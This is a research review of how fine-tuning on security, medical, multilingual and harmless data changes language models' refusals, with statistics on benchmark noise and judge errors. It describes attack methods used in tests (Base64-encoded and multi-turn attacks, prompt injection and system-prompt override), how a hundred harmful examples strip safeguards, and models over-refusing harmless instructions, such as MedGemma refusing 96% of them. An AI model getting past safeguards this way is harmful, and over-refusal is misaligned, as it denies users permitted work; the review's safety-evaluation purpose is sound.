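In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how far safety scores depend on details that most developers would ignore. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on 14,624 examples each from Dolly and Alpaca, two harmless collections of general questions and answers. They used LoRA and kept the learning rate and batch size the same. They trained each model on each dataset five times with different random seeds, which control the chance elements of training, and saved a copy after each of five passes over the data, producing 100 models. They produced another 50 by training Llama on its own answers to the same questions, then tested all 150 on SORRY-Bench.

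Harmful compliance rose substantially in both models after training on either Dolly or Alpaca, but chance affected the size of the rise. After four passes over Dolly, Llama complied with 73% of the harmful requests with one random seed and 82% with another. This was the most extreme case in the study, and some of the gap probably comes from sampling answers at a temperature of 0.7. Even a single model's score changed when Fraser and colleagues repeated the test five times, and fine-tuned models' scores generally varied more than the originals'.

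Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased Llama's average harmful compliance but had no clear effect on Mistral's. The ranges for different seeds overlapped so much that a single Llama run could have led to the opposite conclusion. Training Llama on its own answers did far less damage, which suggests that the unfamiliar content of the data mattered more than the training process itself.

Fraser and colleagues describe both models in these experiments as instruction-tuned, but the versions they name and link to are base models. If they started from base models, part of the rise may come from the models learning to answer requests at all, rather than ceasing to refuse them. The differences between seeds remain whichever versions they used.

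They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service, and the model then complied with harmful requests less often. They think OpenAI adds safeguards during or after the training. A developer who uses such a service is testing the safeguards and the training together, so they can't tell from the score which caused a change.

### Is a rise from 20 to 27 real?

Suppose a model gives 20 harmful answers to 200 requests before specialisation and 27 after. Its harmful-compliance rate has gone from 10% to 13.5%, a rise of 3.5 points. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

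√(0.10 × 0.90 / 200 + 0.135 × 0.865 / 200) = 0.032,

or about 3.2 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 9.8. The result is compatible with no change, but also with a near doubling of harmful answers, so "no significant change" would be a poor summary. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise of this size with independent samples, the developer would need about 1,300 requests for each model.

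Both models answered the same 200 requests, though, and pairing the answers uses that fact. Let b be the number of requests that only the specialised model answered and c the number that only the original answered. The difference is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

If both models answered the same 18 harmful requests, then b is 9 and c is 2, and the standard error falls to 1.6 points. If they both answered only 10 of the same requests, then b is 17 and c is 10, and the standard error is 2.6 points. Pairing helps most when the models mostly agree, which is likely when one was trained from the other. In the first case only 11 verdicts changed, so the formula is rough and an exact test is safer. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2 would occur about 6.5% of the time.

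Sampling several answers to each request reduces the noise further. In an example by Miller, where requests range evenly from ones the model never answers to ones it always answers, two samples per request cut the variance of a score by a third and four cut it by half. No number of samples could cut it by more than two-thirds, because the choice of requests also contributes to the variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that, on a programming test with 164 questions, averaging over repeated answers reduced the paired standard error from about 4 points to between 1 and 2.

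Reworded requests add less information than new ones because a model that refuses one version will often refuse the others. SORRY-Bench's 8,800 reworded requests come from 440 originals, so the standard error calculation has to treat each original and its rewordings as a group. Miller found that ignoring such groups made the standard error of one reading test a third of its correct size.

Safety scores can also differ between training runs. A developer who plans to release one particular model needs to test only that model, but showing whether a training recipe weakens refusals takes several runs. If the scores of models trained with different seeds have a standard deviation of 3 points, the average of five runs still has a standard error of 3/√5, or about 1.3 points, however many requests the developer uses. Paramkusham considers three seeds barely enough to estimate harmful compliance.

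Kaplan suggests checking the procedure by running the test twice on the unchanged model and comparing the results. The difference should be close to zero. If it isn't, the developer knows how much of any later "change" could be noise.

### How judges go wrong

A keyword judge counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot", and as compliance otherwise. It is fast and free, but it misses unusual refusals. *REFLECTOR* (2026) gives the example of "I think it's illegal to do so", which such a judge counts as compliance. The judge also counts an answer as a refusal when the model writes "I cannot" and then helps anyway. Paramkusham found that curly apostrophes in refusals can cause errors too.

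A model judge reads the request and the answer. Xie and colleagues compared judges with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

About 70% of the human labels were refusals, so a judge that called every answer a refusal would match about 70% of them but have a kappa of 0.

| Judge | Kappa |
|---|---|
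| Keyword matching | 0.37 |
| Llama Guard 2, a general safety filter | 0.39 |
| HarmBench's own classifier | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on human labels | 0.81 |

The fine-tuned judge had an advantage because its training data included other models' answers to the same 440 requests. Some general models did badly because they refused to judge. Llama 3 8B, for example, often declined to give a verdict when Xie and colleagues asked it to think step by step first, because the text it was judging contained a harmful request.

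Model judges do much worse on answers to attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with human labels for 6,642 answers, most of which came from attacks on four open models. On a balanced selection, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. Another judge had already flagged all the answers as harmful, so the sample was full of difficult cases and is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary refusals. Adding judges may not help, since they were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong.

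Kaplan argues that a judge's faults matter less in a before-and-after test, because they cancel if they are the same for both models. Suppose a judge catches a share s of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. Then

measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate),

and the measured change is (s − f) times the true change. Bhatt and colleagues checked 465 answers by hand and found that their 2023 judge caught 84% of the harmful ones. If it also flagged 5% of harmless ones, a true rise of 10 points would show up as 7.9, which is too small but in the right direction.

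However, specialisation can change how a model writes, and then the faults may not cancel. Suppose the true rate stays at 10%, but the specialised model words its refusals differently and f rises from 5% to 10%. The measured rate would rise by 4.5 points, from 12.9% to 17.4%, with no change in safety behaviour.

Someone therefore has to read answers from both models, preferably without knowing which model wrote which. The best place to start is with the requests whose verdict changed. In the example with 9 changes one way and 2 the other, that means reading 22 answers, two for each request. The reader also needs to check a random sample of the rest, including answers the judge called refusals, because the judge may have misjudged both models' answers to the same request.

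Whoever grades the answers needs a label for partial compliance. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 answers and resolved their disagreements. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which automatic judges disagreed. Only 132 were labelled as clear refusals or clear compliance, and GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of those.

Recording how harmful each answer is would also help. When a SORRY-Bench prompt asked for insults to use at a family dinner, one of Fraser and colleagues' models replied with a remark about the economy, and the judge recorded it as compliance. The equivalent in security is attack code that does not run. It shows that the model complied with the request, but it is much less useful to an attacker than working code.

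## Safety after specialising in security or medicine

Published comparisons of specialised and general models have produced conflicting results on safety. One academic team trained seven models on security material and found all of them much easier to attack afterwards. Two companies found that their security models answered harmful requests more safely than the general models used for comparison. About half of the medical models became safer. Differences in the teams' training data, starting models and tests may explain much of the disagreement.

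### A large loss after training on attack material

ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025), in *CyberLLMInstruct*, assembled 54,928 pairs of instructions and answers about security. Of these, 35% concern malware and 25% concern phishing and other forms of deception. The sources include official standards, vulnerability records and hacking competitions. They also added malicious material, such as phishing campaigns, malware code and known exploits, to prepare models for malicious prompts. They don't say how many examples are malicious, and they describe them as real attack material in one passage but as harmless pseudocode in another.

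They trained seven open models, with 3.8 to 70 billion weights, for ten passes over the data. At eight examples per update, this came to about 68,660 updates, with a learning rate of up to 0.0002. Each run took less than two days on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The largest model needs 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so they probably compressed it and trained only small added matrices, as LoRA does, although they don't mention this.

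The safety test used DeepEval, an open-source tool that generates attacks and marks the answers. The attacks covered ten risk categories from a list by OWASP, a software security foundation. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the attacks, because its weak safeguards allowed it to, and GPT-4o judged the answers. Combining 25 weaknesses with 11 attack methods gave 275 attacks. Some methods disguise a request in a code such as Base64, and others spread it over several turns of conversation. Scores range from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure).

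The table shows the scores for prompt injection and the accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions from CyberMetric.

| Model | Prompt injection score | Accuracy on 80 questions (%) | Accuracy on 10,000 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 Mini 3.8B | 0.88 → 0.40 | 5.00 → 53.75 | 4.80 → 19.18 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.90 → 0.25 | 78.75 → 81.94 | 74.82 → 88.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.87 → 0.30 | 43.75 → 73.75 | 54.09 → 66.10 |
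| Llama 3 8B | 0.92 → 0.35 | 38.75 → 82.50 | 36.00 → 50.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.95 → 0.15 | 81.25 → 92.50 | 71.25 → 88.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 → 0.25 | 42.50 → 78.75 | 43.28 → 59.79 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.85 → 0.20 | 75.00 → 90.00 | 66.10 → 74.82 |

Every model's score fell in all ten categories. Despite its name, "data and model poisoning" is the category closest to ordinary harmful requests, since DeepEval tests it by trying to get biased, toxic, illegal, graphic or physically dangerous answers. Llama 3.1 8B's score in this category fell from 0.93 to 0.20, so the damage was not limited to prompt injection.

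Prompt injection seems to be one of the 25 weaknesses, which would mean it was tested with only 11 attacks. Even with so small a sample, a fall of 0.80 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is harder to determine.

### What could have caused the fall

The malicious examples are a plausible cause of the decline in safety. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that training on 100 or fewer harmful examples largely removed the safety behaviour of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. One hundred examples would be about one in 550 of the CyberLLMInstruct pairs. Harmful examples may do less damage when mixed with many harmless ones, but a small number might still be enough. ElZemity and colleagues did not train a version without the malicious examples, so their study can't show how learning security vocabulary affects safety on its own. They acknowledge that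 their results can't separate the effects of malicious and harmless data.

It is also unclear which versions of the models were fine-tuned. The paper's references link to base models for six of the seven, and to an instruction-tuned version only for Phi. If the team started from those base models, some of the high initial scores may come from replies that failed to do what the attacker asked. Fine-tuning would then have taught the models to follow instructions, including harmful ones. Phi's prompt injection score fell the least, by 0.48, which fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it. But it would be surprising for a base model to score as high as 0.95, so the links may be wrong.

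Another possibility is that the models stopped following system prompts, the instructions a developer gives before a conversation. DeepEval gives the model a system prompt, and several of its categories test whether an attacker can reveal or override it. The training examples contain only an instruction and an answer. After ten passes over them, a model may follow a system prompt less reliably even if it still refuses a plain request for ransomware.

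A loss of general ability could also lower the scores. It might explain two of Llama 3.1's drops, from 0.95 to 0.25 for resisting misinformation and from 0.94 to 0.40 for avoiding runaway output. Tests of mathematics, programming and general instruction-following could have helped check this, but the team ran only the attacks and CyberMetric.

### The accuracy scores do not establish a trade-off

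ElZemity and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improves performance but reduces safety. Llama 3.1 8B seems to be the clearest example, as its accuracy on the 80 questions rose from 81.25% to 92.50% while its safety scores fell sharply. However, the accuracy scores also have problems.

Phi 3 Mini scored 5% before training, well below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so the marking program probably could not read most of its answers. If so, learning to answer with just a letter would raise its score without any new knowledge. Phi accounts for about a quarter of the average gain on the 80 questions. On the 10,000 questions, it scored 19.18% after training, still below random guessing.

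A more serious doubt comes from comparing the CyberLLMInstruct preprint with the benchmark's own paper, *CyberMetric* (Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues, 2024), which published scores for 25 models on sets of 80, 500, 2,000 and 10,000 questions. Of the preprint's 28 "before" scores, 27 are identical to scores in that paper's table, and the other has two digits swapped. Some belong to different models, with the scores of Llama 3 8B Instruct listed under "Llama 3.1 8B" and those of the older Qwen-7B under "Qwen 2.5 7B". Repeated runs would not normally match this closely, since *CyberMetric* reports that a model's score can vary by 3 to 4 points between runs.

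All 28 "after" scores also appear in the same columns of the older table, under other models' names. For example, the four scores for the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 are those published for Mixtral, Falcon-180B, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo. Mistral's 81.94% is impossible if all 80 questions counted, because 65 correct answers give 81.25% and 66 give 82.50%.

Coincidence can't plausibly explain 28 matches. The preprint says only that its 81.25% baseline agrees with the earlier paper, so the cause of the matches is unknown. Without an explanation or a repeat of the test, these figures are not evidence that fine-tuning improved the models' security knowledge.

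Other measurements make the gains doubtful. Weerawardhena and colleagues tested the official instruction-tuned models on the 500-question set. Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.7% and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 85.9% without specialisation. The CyberLLMInstruct table lists 87.8% for Llama and 64.6% for Qwen after fine-tuning. The prompts and marking differed, but a user would have little reason to prefer the fine-tuned Qwen.

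The safety scores come from a separate test, and the problem with the accuracy table does not show that they are wrong, but it makes an independent repeat more important. For now, the study is evidence that one recipe produced unsafe models. It does not show that gaining security knowledge made them less safe.

### MiST and the source of its refusals

Ovadia and colleagues tested MiST-8B with CyberSecEval's requests for help with attacks. They replaced the benchmark's original judge with one that another team had based on Llama 3.3 and developed to reduce false alarms. Qwen3-8B gave safe responses to 75.8% of the requests, compared with 89.8% for MiST-8B after supervised fine-tuning and 85.3% after DPO.

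If the evaluation used all 1,000 of the benchmark's requests, the standard error of the difference between Qwen and MiST after supervised fine-tuning is about 1.7 points, so the 14-point rise in the safe-response rate is unlikely to be sampling noise. Greater skill alone would not explain the rise either, since it would tend to lower that rate.

It is less clear what the rise shows about specialisation, because the comparison model is labelled ambiguously as "Qwen3-8B (base)". Elsewhere in the paper, "Qwen3-8B" is the official instruction-tuned model, and "Qwen3-8B-Base" is the base model from which the team built MiST-8B. The label probably refers to the instruction-tuned model, with "base" meaning "baseline", in which case MiST-8B handles attack requests more safely than the official model. If it refers to the base model, the rise may show only that instruction tuning teaches a model to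 refuse.

Neither reading shows that existing refusals survived specialisation, because MiST-8B started from a base model. It must have learned most of its refusals later, most likely from Dolci, a public collection of general instruction data. Supervised fine-tuning used 1.92 million Dolci examples, which made up 77% of the tokens, and 307,679 security conversations. In the security conversations, the assistant plays a helpful security expert, sometimes for a user who simulates attacks professionally. On their own, these conversations seem more likely to teach a model to help with attack questions than to refuse them.

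Dolci is public, so anyone could count the refusals in it. A stronger test would be to train one copy of the model with those refusals and another without them. The published safety scores cover only Qwen3-8B and the two versions of MiST-8B, so they don't show whether mid-training made the final model safer or less safe. Testing the safety of the copy that skipped mid-training would have shown this.

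Testing MiST-32B, which began as an instruction-tuned model, would also have been informative, but the published safety evaluation covers only the smaller model.

The drop from 89.8% to 85.3% after DPO is about three standard errors, so it too is probably more than noise. General preference data may have made the model more willing to help with attacks, but it may also have corrected some excessive refusals. These effects can't be separated using the safe-response rate, and the team reported no over-refusal rate. They also tried informal attacks and an internal set of harmful requests. They say MiST matched or beat the baseline, but they give no scores and describe the whole evaluation as preliminary.

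### Foundation-Sec

Cisco's Foundation-Sec models also did better than a general model, this time on HarmBench. Weerawardhena and colleagues reported that the chat version refused or responded safely to 92% of 400 requests. The model card, Foundation AI's *Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct*, gives the exact scores. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the later reasoning version alongside the two older models.

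| Safe responses on HarmBench | Chat model's card | Reasoning model's report |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.43% | 62.75% |
| Foundation-Sec, chat | 91.98% | 95.00% |
| Foundation-Sec, chat, with Llama Guard | 99.25% | – |
| Foundation-Sec, reasoning, with a system prompt | – | 93.00% |
| Foundation-Sec, reasoning, with Llama Guard | – | 98.25% |

Llama's score is almost 10 points lower in the second test and the Foundation-Sec chat model's is 3 points higher, so the gap between them grows from about 20 points to 32. The two models have the same names in both tests, but differences in prompts, sampling or marking could explain the change. Foundation-Sec scores higher in both tests, though the size of its advantage depends heavily on the set-up.

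Part of that advantage may come from Foundation-Sec's system prompt. The developers built this detailed prompt into the chat model's prompt format, so the model receives it unless a user changes or removes it. In internal trials, Weerawardhena and colleagues found that it improved safety. If Llama had no comparable prompt, the test compared a model with safety instructions to one without them. Testing both models with the same system prompt, and then both without one, would isolate the effect of training.

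Like MiST-8B, Foundation-Sec began as a base model, so its refusals had to come from later training or the system prompt. Weerawardhena and colleagues say that the chat version had no dedicated safety training beyond basic instruction tuning. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the reasoning version on about two million worked examples, including some on safety. Over a quarter of the examples were about security, and about a third were about mathematics and programming. They then used reinforcement learning on security, mathematics and instruction-following, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. The penalty may have helped to protect the refusals, but confirming this would require a training run without it.

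HarmBench also provides little evidence of how a model handles requests from its own users. Foundation AI lists plans for simulated attacks among Foundation-Sec's intended uses, but rules out attack plans aimed at specific organisations. A model could refuse nearly every HarmBench request about chemical weapons and still be bad at distinguishing between these two uses, so an overall score of 92% can't show whether Foundation-Sec distinguishes between them correctly.

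The Llama Guard filter raised both versions' scores above 98%. This protection is useful to a company deploying the model, but the filter's refusals don't show how specialisation changed the model itself.

### Medical models in control of a robot

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) compared many specialised models under the same conditions. They tested 72 language models as controllers of a mobile robot in a simulated hospital room. Each model received a description of the room, with its patients, staff and equipment, and a list of 11 actions the robot could perform. It then received one instruction and could refuse or issue commands. A program acknowledged each command as if the robot had carried it out.

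The test had 270 harmful instructions, 30 in each of nine categories, including patient privacy, theft of supplies and delays in an emergency. One instruction was "The emergency alarm panel is sounding. Ignore it." GPT-5.4 judged each response against the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics, and any breach counted as a violation. The average violation rate across all 72 models was 54.4%.

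Nakao and Takemoto paired each of the 14 medical models with a general counterpart. The medical models' violation rate was 3.4 points lower on average, but only seven of them were safer than their counterparts, and the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.451).

The average combines changes in both directions. The UltraMedical models, based on Llama 3 and 3.1, had lower violation rates than their counterparts. Rates were higher for Meditron3 and OpenBioLLM, also based on Llama models, and for the Aloe models, based on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Google's MedGemma had a higher rate than its counterpart at 4 billion weights and a lower one at 27 billion. The comparison also included Med42, but the paper does not describe how its rate changed. Since UltraMedical and Meditron3 both include models based on Llama 3.1, the choice of base model family can't explain the whole difference.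 Their training recipes probably matter, but the study did not compare them.

A non-significant result from 14 pairs can't rule out a moderate average effect, and several pairs come from the same model families, so they are not fully independent. The test also had limited room to detect losses in safety, because Llama models had an average violation rate of 80.7%, and a model at that rate can get worse by only about 19 points. Training might do more damage to a model that starts with strong refusals.

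Nakao and Takemoto point out that models can refuse less reliably when producing structured commands than when writing ordinary prose. A medical model that accepts a harmful request when controlling the robot might still refuse it in a conversation. Some instructions are also hard to recognise as harmful. A command to raise the oxygen supply on a life-support machine sounds like normal care, but it is harmful because the change is unauthorised.

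GPT models wrote the instructions, checked them and judged the answers, so they may share blind spots. The two researchers checked 45 responses by hand and found the judge's scores broadly reasonable, but they did not formally measure agreement with human judges.

They also rewrote every harmful instruction as a harmless one to measure over-refusal. Reminding the 17 least safe models in their prompts to behave responsibly lowered the average violation rate from 90.1% to 84.6%. But it also raised MedGemma 4B's refusal rate on the harmless instructions from 7.0% to 96.3%, which made the robot useless.

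### Why the results differ

The studies differ in so many ways that their disagreement doesn't point to a single cause.

| Study | Training data | Starting model | Training length | Safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElZemity and colleagues | Security examples, some malicious | Unclear; six of seven links lead to base models | Ten passes | Generated attacks, judged by GPT-4o |
| Ovadia and colleagues, MiST-8B | Rewritten security text, then 77% general and 23% security examples | Base model | Two passes in each of the first two stages | Requests for help with attacks, judged by a Llama 3.3 model |
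| Weerawardhena and colleagues | Security text, then mostly general examples | Base model | – | 400 HarmBench requests |
| Yang and colleagues | Security text, then mixed examples, some on safety | Base model | Three passes, then two of reinforcement learning | HarmBench requests |
| Nakao and Takemoto | Medical data, different for each model | Llama, Qwen or Gemma | Different for each model | Instructions to a robot, judged by GPT-5.4 |

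The clearest pattern is that the security models that scored better than a general model had a large share of general examples in their later training, while those that became less safe had only security examples, some of them malicious. General examples may therefore preserve refusals or teach them. But ElZemity and colleagues also repeated their data many more times and tested with deliberate attacks, while the two companies mostly used direct requests. MiST and Foundation-Sec might also do badly against DeepEval's attacks, and the CyberLLMInstruct models might still refuse some direct requests.

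The two companies' results show that a security model can refuse most harmful requests. Both companies started from base models and taught refusal afterwards, so their results do not show whether an instruction-tuned model keeps its refusals after further training on security data. None of the security studies clearly tests this case with harmless data, though it is the one a team faces when it fine-tunes a finished assistant on its own incident reports.

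The effect of the vocabulary itself is also untested. Fraser and colleagues found that compliance with harmful requests rose after training on ordinary questions and answers, so a rise after security training may not be caused by security terms. Isolating the effect of those terms would require a control model given the same amount of harmless training on another subject, with answers of similar length and style.

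One experiment could separate several of these explanations. A team could train a single instruction-tuned model on security examples with and without the malicious ones, and in each case with and without general examples that include refusals. Comparing copies saved after the first and tenth passes would show the effect of training length. Three random seeds for each of the four mixtures would make 12 runs. ElZemity and colleagues needed at most two days per run, so 12 runs would take up to 24 days on one processor, or three days on a machine with eight, plus the time for the general examples. The team would then test each saved model on the same direct requests, attacks and legitimate security questions, with the same system prompt and judge.

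## Adapting a model to another language: skills and refusals

Some teams adapt a model to a language it handles poorly instead of to a field. Their work includes further training of finished assistants on harmless data, a case the security studies did not clearly test. A model may also fail to help with a harmful request because it did not understand the language, which rarely happens in English. This failure can be mistaken for safety until the developer teaches the model the language.

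### What goes into the training

Most of the new training text is ordinary writing in the target language, such as news, books and web pages. Developers usually mix in English, code and mathematics as replay, to limit forgetting. Then they train the model on requests and answers. Native speakers can write these, but teams more often translate them from English or generate them with another model. A team can also add tokens for the language. Smith and colleagues, for instance, gave their model a larger vocabulary that encodes Hindi in 2.4 times fewer tokens. Three recent projects, for Estonian, Slovene and Basque, seem to have kept the tokenizers they started with.

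Translation can help when a language has little text available. *BYOL* (2026) describes a recipe for Chichewa and Māori that combines real web text, machine translations of educational web pages, and English pages from the same collection. The recipe also uses both languages in supervised fine-tuning.

In *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) adapted the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to Estonian. Their main training mixture had 35.7 billion tokens: 8.6 billion of Estonian, 9.5 billion of mathematics, 7.4 billion of text with instructions added, 6.9 billion of English and 3.3 billion of code. They then trained the model on 766,000 instruction examples and a general set of preference pairs, both mostly in English.

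The resulting assistant followed Estonian instructions better than Meta's official one, but it did worse on several English tests. The team then added a "chat vector", the difference between the weights of Meta's instruction-tuned model and those of its base model:

new weights = adapted weights + 0.5 × (instruction-tuned weights − base weights).

They left the embeddings unchanged.

| Test | Official Llama 3.1 8B | Adapted | Adapted, with chat vector |
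|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, Estonian | 38.0 | 51.7 | 61.4 |
| Estonian grammar | 65.7 | 69.2 | 83.1 |
| Estonian national exams | 50.0 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Following instructions, English | 81.1 | 75.3 | 81.7 |
| School mathematics, English | 77.1 | 72.0 | 77.3 |
| General knowledge, English | 69.6 | 63.9 | 66.1 |
| TruthfulQA, English | 52.4 | 36.6 | 36.4 |

The chat vector restored the model's English mathematics and instruction-following with very little computation. It did not improve the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, which stayed 16 points below the official model's. It also improved the model's Estonian, which is surprising because the official model handles Estonian badly. Dorkin and colleagues suggest that the vector holds instruction-following patterns that do not depend on the language. It may transfer some refusals too, but they did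 not test this, and they warn against assuming that their models are as safe as the originals.

They also compared training on the mixed data with training on Estonian text alone. Estonian speakers had no significant overall preference between the two models, and preferred the one trained on the mixture in only one respect, following a sequence of instructions. Because the speakers judged conversations in Estonian, their votes don't show how much English each model kept.

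The Slovene project used far more data. In *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language*, Vreš, Arčon and colleagues (2026) trained the base version of Gemma 3 12B on about 140 billion tokens of Slovene, English, Croatian, Bosnian and Serbian. They began with English and Slovene versions of the same documents, sometimes alternating paragraph by paragraph, to help the model connect the two. Training took about 140,000 processor-hours on one supercomputer, plus time on other machines.

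The Slovene model scored 52.7% on a set of difficult science questions in Slovene, compared with 45.1% for Google's own assistant of the same size. It scored lower than Google's assistant on school mathematics (68.9% compared with 74.3%) and on one version of TruthfulQA (54.0% compared with 58.3%). Vreš and colleagues suspect that the solved examples in the prompts for those two tests lowered its scores, because the model needs more work on long inputs. All their tests involved Slovene, so they don't measure how much English the model lost.

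Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, tested which starting model and data work best for Basque. They trained 17 versions of Llama 3.1 8B on different combinations of 3.5 billion tokens of Basque text, a million English instructions with answers, and Basque translations of those instructions. Llama itself wrote the English instructions and answers, so the models could not learn from a stronger model.

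Versions that started from the instruction-tuned model did better than those that started from the base model. This is the opposite of what Ovadia and colleagues and Levi and colleagues found in security, perhaps because the Basque team had only Llama's own examples for teaching a base model to follow instructions. With Basque text and English instructions, the average score on nine Basque tests rose from 50.8 to 62.3. Adding the translated instructions barely changed it, to 62.4. The Basque text mattered much more, and leaving it out lowered the score by up to 12 points when the model had no other Basque training.

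The versions that started from the instruction-tuned model generally lost accuracy in English and Spanish. The version trained on Basque text and English instructions lost the least accuracy in those two languages and gained the most in Basque.

### Refusals after adaptation

Sainz and colleagues also tested refusals, using clearly harmful requests and similar-looking harmless ones in both Basque and English. The adapted models they tested had been trained on Basque text and English instructions, with no added safety training.

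| Model | Harmful compliance in Basque | Harmful compliance in English |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, official instruction-tuned model | 8% | 4% |
| 8B, adapted from the instruction-tuned model | 24% | 16% |
| 8B, adapted from the base model | 44% | 20% |
| 70B, official instruction-tuned model | 20% | 8% |
| 70B, adapted from the instruction-tuned model | 4% | 4% |

Adaptation seems to have weakened refusals in the small model and strengthened them in the large one. However, every rate is a multiple of 4%, which suggests that the test had only 25 harmful requests in each language. If so, the rise from 8% to 24% is a rise from two harmful answers to six. The evidence for a real effect is strongest if only four verdicts changed, all in the same direction. Even then, if changes in either direction were equally likely, all four would match one time in eight. The large model's improvement in Basque, from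 five harmful answers to one, is just as uncertain.

The official 8B model's low harmful-compliance rate in Basque is misleading because, as Sainz and colleagues found, the model understood Basque instructions so poorly that it gave confused but harmless answers. Teaching such a model Basque can raise its rate without weakening any refusals. Better understanding of Basque does not explain the rise in English from 4% to 16%, though that rise may amount to only three answers.

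Other adapted models have shown clearer losses in safety. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) reports on two models built by continuing the pretraining of Llama 3 8B, one for Thai and one for Nordic languages. Attacks on them succeeded about two to three times as often as on the original. The comparison does not separate the effect of the new language from other changes the developers may have made.

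The format of the training text may also matter. Chen and Lee (2024), in *InstructionCP*, trained two versions of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B on 0.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They used plain text for one version and, for the other, put the model's chat markers around each text, as if the assistant had written it in reply to an empty message.

On a test of toxic output in Chinese, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.14, the plain-text version 0.26 and the version with chat markers 0.16. In English conversation, the plain-text version's score fell from 7.8 out of 10 to 4.3, while the version with chat markers scored 7.6. The toxicity results are only indirect evidence about refusals, because toxic output is not the same as compliance with harmful requests. But adding the markers takes almost no effort, so a team that starts from an instruction-tuned model could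 easily try them.

Vreš and colleagues included 459 human-written safety examples in the last training stage of their Slovene model, about 0.5% of the examples in that stage. They reported no refusal test, so readers can't tell from their results whether this was enough.

### A thousand harmless examples in nine languages

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) varied the language of the training data while keeping its content nearly the same. They used Google's Gemini to write 1,000 English requests and answers modelled on the Dolly collection, and checked by hand that none touched on safety. They then used Gemini to translate the data into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog.

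The team used LoRA to fine-tune six instruction-tuned models: Gemma 3 (1 and 4 billion weights), Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion) and Qwen3 (0.6 and 4 billion). A thousand examples are far too few to teach a language, so the experiment shows the effects of ordinary fine-tuning in different languages rather than those of training on billions of tokens of new text.

Each of the six models was trained in each of the nine languages with three random seeds, once for one pass over the data and once for three. This produced 6 × 9 × 3 × 2 = 324 models. The six originals and 27 models used to check the training settings brought the total to 357.

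They tested the models on SORRY-Bench, in English and in the training language. Native speakers reviewed every translated request and rewrote the inaccurate ones. A translation model translated the non-English answers into English, and SORRY-Bench's fine-tuned Mistral judge classified each answer as complying or not. The table shows harmful-compliance rates for the smallest model in each family before and after one pass, averaged over the three seeds.

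| Model | Training language | English requests | Requests in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | same test |
| | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | same test |
| | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | same test |
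| | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

Training on the same harmless content more than doubled Gemma's compliance with harmful English requests but lowered Qwen's. Qwen's compliance fell in both kinds of test for every training language except Chinese. Qwen also answered fewer harmless requests after training, so the fall may reflect general damage to the model rather than better recognition of harmful requests.

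The results for Gemma 3 4B are the strongest argument for testing in more than one language. Training the model in English hardly changed how often it complied with harmful English requests, and training it in other languages generally made it comply with them less often. But after training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before, an increase that a developer testing only in English would have missed.

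Llama 3.2 3B complied with more English requests after training in any of the nine languages. When the team tested it in the language it was trained on, compliance rose only for English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish.

### What might explain the differences

Hawkins and colleagues tested whether changes in general ability after fine-tuning could explain the changes in refusals, and found no consistent relationship. They measured ability with TinyMMLU, a shortened version of the MMLU knowledge test. In Gemma 3 1B, ability and harmful compliance tended to rise together. In Llama 3.2 1B, compliance rose while ability fell. In Gemma 3 4B and both Qwen models, compliance with English requests generally fell while ability held steady or improved. Developers therefore can't assume that refusals are stable because a knowledge score is.

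In two-thirds of cases, training a model in a language other than English raised its compliance in that language by a larger factor than English training raised its compliance in English. Where English training made a model refuse more, as it did mainly with Qwen, training in other languages often increased refusals even more.

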